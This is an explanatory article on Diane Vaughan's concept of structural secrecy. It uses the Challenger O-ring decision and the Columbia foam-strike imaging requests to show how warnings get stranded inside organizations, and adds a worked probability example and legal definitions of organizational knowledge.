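# Structural secrecy: how organizations fail to act on warnings they already hold, from NASA and Boeing to AI developers

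## What structural secrecy is

Structural secrecy is the way an organization's own structure keeps information from people who need it, without anyone having to hide it. Departments divide the work, experts write for other experts, and reports lose detail as they move up the hierarchy, so a warning that someone in the organization holds never reaches the person who could act on it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the problem while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the term is the title of the seventh chapter of her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Aircraft manufacturers, carmakers and the companies that train large AI models also divide hazardous work among many people, and after something goes wrong they may find that one of those people had the warning all along.

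Vaughan came to the idea partly by luck. In December 1985, according to a 1996 interview in Times Higher Education, the organizers of a panel on secrecy in organizations asked her for a paper, and a month later Challenger broke apart. She first thought the case was one of misconduct. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had reported that managers at NASA, the US space agency, broke internal rules and suppressed information. But Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that in the thirteenth month of the project she checked the most controversial of these alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules, so she dropped her hypothesis and started again.

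Vaughan settled on a broad definition. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) describes structural secrecy as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, impedes both knowledge and understanding of what goes on at work. Understanding matters because people can know a fact without recognizing the warning in it. People well outside the team responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets knew that seals were coming back damaged, but they did not grasp how serious the damage was.

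### How the information disappears

One source of structural secrecy is the division of labour. As an organization grows, people in one part of it can no longer see what people in another part are doing, and having offices in different cities makes this worse. A technician who records an odd measurement may not know that a team elsewhere is about to make a decision that depends on it, and the team doesn't know to ask for it. Everyone is doing their job properly, but the measurement doesn't reach the team because no routine passes it on. A unit whose information doesn't routinely reach others who could use it is called a knowledge silo.

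Hierarchy adds social distance to physical distance. A warning has to pass through several managers, each of whom decides whether it is worth the next one's time, and people near the bottom have to guess whether it is their place to speak. One engineer told investigators in 1986 that it would have been right to do everything possible to stop things, "but, you know, really I'm not of that grade structure." NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and Vaughan (2006) found in *Changing NASA* that the same reticence had preceded both accidents. People on the edge of the issue, because of their location, expertise or rank, had information but did not feel able to raise it.

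Specialist language causes trouble for both experts and outsiders, because words that experts use every day lose their force for them but keep their ordinary meaning for everyone else. NASA graded the possible effects of each part's failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts shared the grade "catastrophe" with the boosters. A contractor's engineer used the word in a 1985 memo. The commission later read it as a dire warning, but by Vaughan's account, colleagues at the time read it as a category label. Managers and engineers who wanted to convey real worry to each other talked about having "a bad day".

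Information also gets lost when people summarize it. Before every launch NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, four tiers of meetings in which engineers defended their risk assessments to more and more senior people. At the lowest tier they brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day. By the top tier the case was down to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. This can happen without anyone cheating, because doubts take the longest to explain and so are easy to cut. Sending everything to everyone doesn't solve the problem either. Vaughan points out that rules guaranteeing wide distribution can give people so much paper that they leave a lot of it unread. The presidential commission lost information through summaries too. It had three months, so it relied on government investigators, who conducted 160 interviews averaging 40 to 60 transcript pages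 each and then briefed the commissioners on what seemed important. Vaughan traces some of the commission's mistakes to information lost in this process.

Senior people therefore depend on what subordinates flag. NASA's reviewers readily challenged the engineers, and some had no other task than to find flaws in their work. But the reviewers had not run the tests themselves, so they could only criticize the analysis they were given. The internal safety offices relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. The external safety panel was independent, but it inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious. A wrong assumption made at the lowest level could therefore pass every level of review and look better established after each one.

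### Getting used to it

That explains why outsiders did not step in. To explain why the engineers closest to the boosters kept recommending launch, Vaughan uses a separate concept, the normalization of deviance, which is the gradual acceptance of a departure from expected performance because earlier departures did no harm. According to *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006), NASA accepted a first anomaly in the years before the Challenger accident, then more and more of them, until flying with damaged seals was routine. The same steps repeated from flight to flight. Engineers found damage they had not predicted, treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it and concluded that the design could tolerate it. The next flight came home safely, and its success became the precedent for accepting the next anomaly.

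Normalization changes how people interpret the information they have, while structural secrecy limits who has it and in what form. Either can happen without the other. Two people in a workshop can get used to a faint smell of gas with no hierarchy between them, and a large firm can mislay a memo about a hazard too new for anyone to have gotten used to. The two are harder to correct when they occur together. A team that has stopped worrying sends its superiors a reassuring assessment, they approve it because it is all they can see, and the team takes the approval as confirmation.

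The sociologist Barry Turner had reached part of this idea a decade before the Challenger accident. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, studied the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that trouble had been building for years before each one. During this "incubation period", events accumulate that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard, but people miss or misread them until a trigger exposes them. Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Barry Turner*, list the reasons he gave for this failure, among them rigid beliefs, a "decoy" problem that draws attention from a bigger one, disregard of complaints from outsiders, and reluctance to fear the worst. Turner also thought that an investigator should work out how knowledge was distributed in the organization before the accident. Vaughan credits him with that and adds an account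 of what shapes the distribution, including competition, organizational structure and regulation.

When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because explaining why a warning stalled doesn't show that nobody could have pushed it further. People also create the structures. In passages that Bills and colleagues quote, Turner observed that powerful groups get to specify which hazards they recognize and which precautions they think necessary.

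### Four situations, and concealment

The claim that an organization "knew" about a danger can describe at least four different situations. In the table, the decision-maker is the person or body with authority over the launch, release, test or report.

| Situation | What people in the organization had | Would passing it on have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No warning held | Nothing; no unit had noticed the hazard | No. Somebody first had to look |
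| Stranded warning | One unit had enough to justify action, but it never reached the decision-maker | Yes |
| Scattered pieces | Several units had parts of the picture, none of them alarming alone | Only if someone put the parts together |
| Rejected warning | The decision-maker received the warning, understood it and went ahead | No. It had already arrived |

These failures need different remedies. More testing helps when no unit held a warning, but not when a warning was stranded. A stranded warning needs escalation, meaning that someone passes it to a person with authority to stop or change the activity. Better reporting lines don't help when the decision-maker heard the warning and dismissed it. Structural secrecy explains stranded warnings and scattered pieces, and sometimes missing warnings too, when the people able to run a test never learn that anyone needs it.

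A stranded warning is hardest to distinguish from a rejected one. Suppose a report of damage reaches the top labeled "acceptable risk", and the decision-maker reads it and approves. On Vaughan's reading this is still structural secrecy, because the seriousness of the damage was lost on the way up. A critic could answer that the decision-maker knew enough to ask a second question and chose not to. Which view is right depends on what was in the report and what the decision-maker could have been expected to make of it, so it has to be settled from the documents in each case.

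Concealment is different because it involves a person deliberately withholding information from someone entitled to it. In ordinary speech, secrecy nearly always implies intent, and *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy* adopts a 1982 definition by the philosopher Sissela Bok that makes intention essential. Vaughan's use of the word can therefore easily be misread. AHRQ PSNet's 2005 summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision*, on a US health agency's patient-safety site, attributes to her the idea of "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", as if the units had been guarding their information, but Vaughan argues the opposite in her own texts.

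Concealment can occur in any of the four situations. A manager can deliberately hide a stranded warning, keep two teams apart so that they don't share what they know, or deny afterward that a warning ever came. From outside, the result may look just like structural secrecy, so telling them apart depends on evidence of intent: what the person knew, who was entitled to hear it, and whether the silence followed normal procedure. Some cases fall between the two. *Concerted ignorance*, a study of how people in organizations construct cover-ups, describes co-workers negotiating what they will know about each other's performance. Nobody in such an arrangement hides a particular fact, but the organization's structure doesn't fully explain the gap in knowledge either.

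### Why three small signals can make one large one

Scattered pieces are the least intuitive of the four, so here is an example with invented numbers. An organization has 100,000 projects, of which 1,000 (1%) contain a certain hazard and 99,000 are safe. Three units each run a different check on every project. Each check produces a warning sign in half of the hazardous projects and a tenth of the safe ones, so a sign is five times as likely in a hazardous project. The organization's rule is to stop any project whose chance of being hazardous reaches 10%.

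On one project, each of the three units sees its own sign. The first unit knows only about its own sign, which appears in 500 hazardous projects and 9,900 safe ones. It calculates the chance of a hazard as 500 in 10,400, or about 5%. That is below the threshold, so the unit carries on. The other two units do the same calculation and also carry on.

If any two units had shared what they had seen, the answer would have changed. Two given signs appear together in 250 hazardous projects and 990 safe ones, so a project with both has about a 20% chance of being hazardous, twice the threshold. All three appear together in 125 hazardous projects and 99 safe ones, which raises the chance to about 56%. The project that went ahead was therefore more likely than not to be hazardous, even though every unit had applied the rule correctly. In general, the probability with *n* signs is 5ⁿ / (5ⁿ + 99).

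The calculation assumes that among hazardous projects, and separately among safe ones, seeing one unit's sign makes another's no more or less likely. If all three units were reading the same faulty gauge, the second and third signs would add no information and the pooled figure would stay at 5%. Signals inside a real organization often share a source to some degree, and pooling them then yields a figure below 56%.

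A manager might try to fix this by asking each unit to report any hazard it considers at least 10% likely. All three units would report nothing, but that would be no reassurance, because each would report nothing whether or not it had seen its sign. Asking units to report every sign works better but produces many false alarms. More than a quarter of all projects would generate at least one report, about 97% of those projects would be safe, and the reports would again pile up unread.

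### What did the organization know?

Suppose the hazard was real and people were hurt. Nobody in the organization had thought the probability of the hazard was above 5%, though together they had enough information to put it at 56%. What should a court, a regulator or the public say the organization knew?

The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Actual knowledge is what a person is aware of, and in the example each unit has actual knowledge of only its own sign. Imputed knowledge is knowledge held by an employee or agent that the law treats as the organization's own, so the organization would know all three signs, but separately. Collective knowledge is the sum of what the members know, attributed to the organization even if no member knows the whole. This goes much further than imputed knowledge, and courts disagree about it. It is also less clear than it sounds, because an organization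 can have all three signs on file without having drawn the conclusion from them.

Constructive knowledge means that a person or organization is treated as knowing something they did not know, because reasonable care would have revealed it. The argument is then about how the organization arranged its work rather than what its people knew. It turns on whether a careful organization would have assigned someone to compare the three signs, and how many false alarms it should have tolerated to do so.

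## Challenger, 1986: the O-ring warnings and the launch decision

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had worried about these joints for years, and the evening before the launch they recommended waiting for warmer weather. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) remains the main record of who heard the engineers' warnings.

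### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders packed with solid fuel. Workers joined the cylinders at the launch site, so engineers called the connections field joints. The rim of one cylinder slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint behind a layer of heat-resistant putty. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup.

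In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a case with water and found that the metal parts bent away from each other, opening a gap that the design should have closed. This "joint rotation" could leave the secondary ring touching nothing. Thiokol didn't think it would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent up the management chain in 1978 and 1979, but the commission found no reply to either.

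NASA at first rated the joint Criticality 1R, meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1, which meant the joint no longer counted as having a backup. Flying without one required a waiver, which NASA headquarters signed the following March, a week before the next flight. The crew now officially depended on a single ring, but Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle program at the time, told the commission that he had still expected two working seals except when the parts fitted unusually badly. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing "1R" in their tracking documents long afterward.

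Damage first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in the laboratory. Managers accepted that margin of about 5% as a reason to keep flying. In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches. It had never sealed, and gas had begun to burn the secondary ring. This was a nozzle joint, built differently from a field joint, and Marshall blamed a pre-flight leak check that could miss a bad ring.

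The evidence about cold came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature yet. Soot had blown past the primary ring in two field joints. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected them, said the grease between the rings was as black as coal. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the rubber kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. A real joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol sent Marshall these results in August 1985.

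### What each level received

In the Flight Readiness Reviews, Thiokol was at Level IV and Marshall's project managers were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters in Washington, was at Level I.

The temperature finding reached Level III. On 31 January 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked for a full history of the erosion, and in February he took an 18-page briefing to the next review, including the conclusion that cold had made the leakage more likely. For the Level I review nine days later, Marshall cut the briefing to one chart, which described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and left out temperature. Claiming redundancy did more harm than shortening the briefing, because NASA had formally decided two years earlier that it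 couldn't count on the second seal.

After the discovery in June 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Marshall's rules barred further flights until someone fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but the Rogers Commission found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one. In December, with the repair unfinished, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system. The engineer who drafted the request said he did it "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request but that staff logged the closure by mistake, so the constraint never came up in the review of Challenger's flight.

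Aldrich later identified other ways he might have found out. Marshall didn't class erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports on it. Marshall also arranged the money for new test casings directly with headquarters. Aldrich said he would have realized that something was going on if the budget had passed through his office.

Headquarters received one thorough account of the erosion on 19 August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every known case. The managers described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the history of erosion alone should have led headquarters to demand a repair before the next flight.

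### The evening of 27 January

Forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties overnight. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, gathered his engineers and then phoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior booster manager at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, who asked for a call with NASA. After a short first discussion at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Lovingood phoned Reinartz afterward to say that they shouldn't launch if Thiokol persisted, and that Reinartz should alert Aldrich.

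The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, none of them from Level I or II. Boisjoly said that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone asked him to quantify the risk, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F, and he replied that there had been much more on the cold flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, supported him.

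NASA's managers objected. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled, though he added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

Thiokol stayed on mute for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

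McDonald, who was with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida, kept arguing. He told them he wouldn't want to be the one explaining this launch to a board of inquiry. They replied that it wasn't his concern, but that they would pass his points on in an advisory capacity. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich. They discussed rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters and touched on ice at the launch pad, but didn't mention the O-rings. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference.

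Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy's director Richard Smith all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. Reinartz and Mulloy did tell William Lucas, Marshall's director, at 7 p.m. that there was a concern and at 5 a.m. that it had been resolved. He also learned that some people at Thiokol had initially wanted to wait for 53°F, but by then he had seen Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch.

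On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the area where the joint would fail. The crew didn't report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

### The flights left off the chart

The case for a temperature effect looked weaker than it was, because the discussion covered only flights with damaged seals. Seven flights had damaged field-joint rings, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and on their own they show no clear trend. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), a reanalysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley whose introduction is reprinted by Cherry, in *Challenger*, explains that the undamaged flights were missing because people felt they contributed no information. The full list of 23 flights in Simonoff (1999) shows how much they contributed:

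| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

With the last column included, the table shows that every cold flight had damage and most warm ones had none. Without that column, damage looks about as common in warm weather as in cold. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 1 in 253.

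Accounts differ on who left out the flights without O-ring damage. *Case study*, from an online statistics textbook, attributes the chart to the booster engineers, while the commission wrote that the managers had compared only the flights with damage.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. Here the probability *p* that a given primary ring suffers damage depends on its temperature *t*:

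log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Fitting this equation to Simonoff's list, with six primary field-joint rings on each flight, gives *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156. The estimated chance of damage to each ring is 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature the three statisticians used for the launch. By that estimate, Challenger would have had about five damaged rings out of six.

A damaged ring can still seal, so they also estimated the chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. The first figure is partly guesswork, because no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F and the estimate had to reach 22 degrees beyond the data. The failed joint may also have been colder than the 31°F they assumed. According to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (1986), Thiokol calculated after the accident that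 the joint had been at 16°F, partly because liquid hydrogen in the fuel tank had drawn heat from it.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle far below 2%. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers estimated roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers' estimates also differed. For the main engines, Marshall's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while engineers at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000. Feynman also criticized the claim that the seals had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He wrote that a bridge has no safety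 factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load.

### Does Vaughan excuse the managers?

The commission blamed poor communication and bad management. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves instead of reporting them to their superiors, and that Thiokol reversed its advice, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

Vaughan had dropped her own theory of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls discovering from the testimony that the commissioners hadn't understood NASA's language. Mulloy testified, for instance, that a launch constraint obliged him to present the latest evidence at each review and show that it was still within past experience, though a waived constraint sounds like a safety rule that someone ignored. On Vaughan's reading, the managers behaved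 that evening as NASA had taught them to. They challenged an argument that had no numbers to support it, and they considered the matter closed once the contractor had settled its position.

Some of the testimony supports her. Hardy had refused to overrule Thiokol. Mulloy said no launch rule covered joint temperature, so he needed no waiver and had no reason to involve Aldrich. Marshall's managers couldn't hear the argument in Utah while the line was muted, and no engineer spoke up when Reinartz asked for dissent.

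Critics answer that Marshall's managers had already heard a plain recommendation not to launch. If safety had come first, they argue, the objections of the two engineers who knew the seals best would have settled the matter. Boisjoly testified that NASA normally expected contractors to prove a flight was safe, but that evening the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. Lund agreed, and said he had realized only days later that the roles had switched. McDonald could see why NASA might dispute the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Mason, however, said NASA's reaction had made little difference to him. Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, in *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, treat the relation between individual and organizational responsibility as the case's underlying ethical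 problem.

Vaughan replies that blame doesn't explain enough. She objects to theories of misconduct that concentrate on how people weigh consequences and ignore how their preferences formed. If NASA had replaced Mulloy with someone trained in the same reviews, that person might well have demanded the same proof from Boisjoly. This is a good answer to the charge that the managers knowingly gambled with seven lives.

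Structural secrecy explains less well why Aldrich wasn't told about the dispute, because the structure made silence easy but not necessary. Mulloy and Reinartz had him on the phone within half an hour of the teleconference, with McDonald still protesting nearby, and mentioning the dispute would have taken a minute. Reinartz told the commission that the decision not to escalate was his. His deputy, Lovingood, worked under the same rules and had the same information from the first call, yet had thought that Aldrich should know.

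It is less certain that telling Aldrich would have saved the crew. Thomas testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, and the commission thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But that morning another contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it couldn't assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the pad. He took this as a caution rather than an objection, and NASA launched. A brief message that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it might have met the same response. Lucas had received much the same message and done nothing, although he testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch.

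### Who had the warning

By the morning of the launch, the same objection had reached different people in very different forms.

| People | What they had heard | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mason, Lund, Kilminster and the fourth Thiokol manager | The engineers' full case and their continuing opposition | Rejected warning |
| Mulloy, Reinartz and Hardy | The 53°F recommendation and its reversal; Mulloy and Reinartz also heard McDonald's protests | Rejected warning |
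| Lucas | A concern, now resolved, and a hint of the original recommendation | Between rejected and stranded |
| Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and Smith | Nothing about the objection | Stranded warning |

Structural secrecy explains the last row and much of the history behind it, including the one-page chart, the unreported constraint and the erosion that nobody logged as an anomaly. It doesn't explain the first two rows, although normalization helps explain why the people in them found the warning easy to reject. The commission's evidence doesn't establish concealment either. Mulloy maintained that the problem he hadn't reported belonged at his level and that Thiokol had settled it.

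NASA and Thiokol failed to establish the link between cold and O-ring damage for a different reason. Nobody at either organization had compared temperature and damage across all the flights, so there was no comparison for managers to reject or leave out of reports. They had the temperatures and the inspection results, and the commission concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the pattern.

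## Columbia, 2003: the foam strike and the photographs never taken

The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the next day. They and their contractors asked three times for photographs of the wing in orbit, but nobody took any. The fullest account is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which reproduces emails, logs and meeting transcripts from the flight.

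### Why foam looked harmless

NASA's design rules said the tank must not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, so the heat shield only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly a one-ounce weight falling an inch. Foam came off anyway, on at least 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. The shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights. According to *NASA Cultures*, the damage began to seem normal even before the first launch, because the designers had expected to replace damaged tiles. Worried engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, but not about the foam.

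Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand where the tank was attached to the orbiter. The ramp lost foam on about a tenth of flights. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a piece hit one of the boosters. NASA's film analysts wanted to class this as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have obliged the shuttle program to fix the problem or justify flying with it before the next launch. A meeting chaired by the program manager, Ron Dittemore, instead assigned someone to study it, and the deadline for the study slipped until after Columbia's flight.

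Linda Ham attended that meeting and the review that cleared the next shuttle to fly on the grounds that foam had never caused serious harm. She chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of Columbia's flight. On 21 January, during the flight, she emailed Dittemore about the earlier reasoning: "Rationale was lousy then and still is." The Board thought she was worried about the next launch rather than Columbia. A delay could have held up a space station module that headquarters wanted in orbit by February 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver counting down to that date.

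### The flight, day by day

Columbia lifted off on Thursday 16 January. The foam was 21 to 27 inches long, according to a case study by NASA (2013), and hit at more than 400 miles per hour. It struck the underside of the wing around the reinforced carbon-carbon panels, which were made of a heat-resistant material and protected the front edge. Tiles protected most of the rest of the underside.

On Friday the analysts who review launch films found the strike. One camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing, so they couldn't tell what damage the foam had done. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting pictures from the military. The group also emailed its film clip to hundreds of people. By 4:28 that afternoon, before any analysis had started, two senior managers had decided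 the problem could wait until after the holiday weekend. They were Ralph Roe, who ran the program's vehicle engineering office, and Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance, the contractor that operated the shuttle. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

On Sunday Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed a manager to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, but he never got an answer. He and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance led the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. The team met informally on Monday and formally on Tuesday, and agreed it needed pictures.

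Two more requests went out on Tuesday. Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager with staff on the team, phoned Lambert Austin, who headed systems integration at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Austin then asked a Defense Department office what it would take to get images. Rocha emailed Paul Shack, who managed shuttle engineering at Johnson: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

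Hale acted on Page's request on Wednesday morning. He phoned a military representative without asking Ham, and US Strategic Command began looking for ways to photograph the shuttle. Austin told Ham about the effort he and Hale had started. She asked Roe, two other managers and a flight director whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said no. NASA called off the military at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of asking for help.

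| Request | Who knew | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Page to Hale, 17 January | Hale; Ham learned on 22 January that he had contacted the military | Ham stopped the military's preparations |
| White to Austin, 21 January | Austin and Hale; Austin probably mentioned White's call to Ham | The same order ended it |
| Rocha to Shack, 21 January | Shack and other engineering managers at Johnson; Ham said she didn't know the team wanted images | Shack told Rocha that Roe's side wasn't asking for outside help |

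The engineers took Shack's message as a final refusal. They didn't realize that Ham's decision was partly a response to Hale's call. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command.

On Thursday Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to try to get the pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would still have to agree. Conte raised the request anyway with the flight director Leroy Cain, who made inquiries and called it "a dead issue". That night another flight director told the astronauts about the strike in case a reporter asked, and assured them there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

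NASA had one more chance to get photographs on 29 January, when William Readdy, the head of space flight at headquarters, discussed an offer of military help. He was willing to accept it, but only as a low priority that didn't interfere with other work, and the military took no pictures.

### Who is asking?

A request for pictures was supposed to go from the engineers supporting the flight to the Mission Management Team, and then to a flight controller who dealt with the military. Page, White and Rocha all used other channels. Under NASA's procedures, Rocha's team should have been a "Tiger Team", with set duties and a channel to the program's managers, but nobody designated it one. Its members had no guidance except a deadline, so they used the chain of command they knew, in Johnson's engineering directorate. Managers then saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something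 the flight needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the team's lack of connection to the managers the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

Managers applied the rule about channels unevenly. Several relied on informal talks with Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert who told them early on that any damage would be a maintenance matter. He wasn't an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked how far his expertise extended. Managers also cited poor resolution as a reason not to seek military pictures, though nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good those pictures could be.

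Ham's question about a requirement also meant that engineers had to prove there was danger, as they had on the eve of the Challenger launch, and the Board criticized NASA for this. A manager told Madera that the program would seek images only for a "mandatory need". The engineers thought the need was obvious, but they needed images to show that the wing was in danger, and they couldn't get them without showing that first.

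Structural secrecy explains much of this, including how Ham could cancel the pictures without speaking to the people who needed them, but it doesn't explain why she didn't look for them. She knew that someone wanted images and that a team was studying the strike, and she had time to make several calls. She also asked whether foam could ever cause serious damage. A few hours after the cancellation, Austin replied that it could lead to structural failure during re-entry, and he named the carbon panels among the critical areas.

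### How the uncertainty disappeared

The team estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × F^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

*p* is the depth, and *L*, *d* and *F* are the debris's length, diameter and density. *V* is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and *V₀* is the speed needed to break the coating. *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density. At a given speed, debris twice as long and twice as wide goes twice as deep.

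Engineers had checked the Crater formula with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The team estimated Columbia's foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the largest of these, and the Board later estimated it at 1,200, or 400 times. The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. He didn't consult Boeing's experienced analysts in California, who had just handed this work over to Houston. The shuttle program had predicted that the move would increase risk.

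Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate the full thickness of the tile, which could have exposed the aluminum beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. But those tests used pieces the size of a marker pen, and Crater may not overestimate the damage from a piece the size of a suitcase.

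A similar formula for the carbon panels, tested only with ice, predicted that a strike would penetrate them at angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had foam hitting the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it wouldn't get through, and they concentrated on the tiles. After the accident, the Board traced the fatal breach to a carbon panel.

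The team presented its results at 7 a.m. on Friday 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the flight's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and it showed only in its last lines how much larger the foam was than anything in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose critique the Board reprinted, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. He also found "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide, with meanings ranging from barely detectable to enough damage to kill everyone. The Board objected more generally to NASA's use of slides instead of technical papers.

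That briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later McCormack gave the Mission Management Team a three-minute version without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. According to the transcript, he didn't mention that the model had never been tested on anything close to that size. Ham asked whether the damage would only mean replacing tiles, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes didn't mention the foam.

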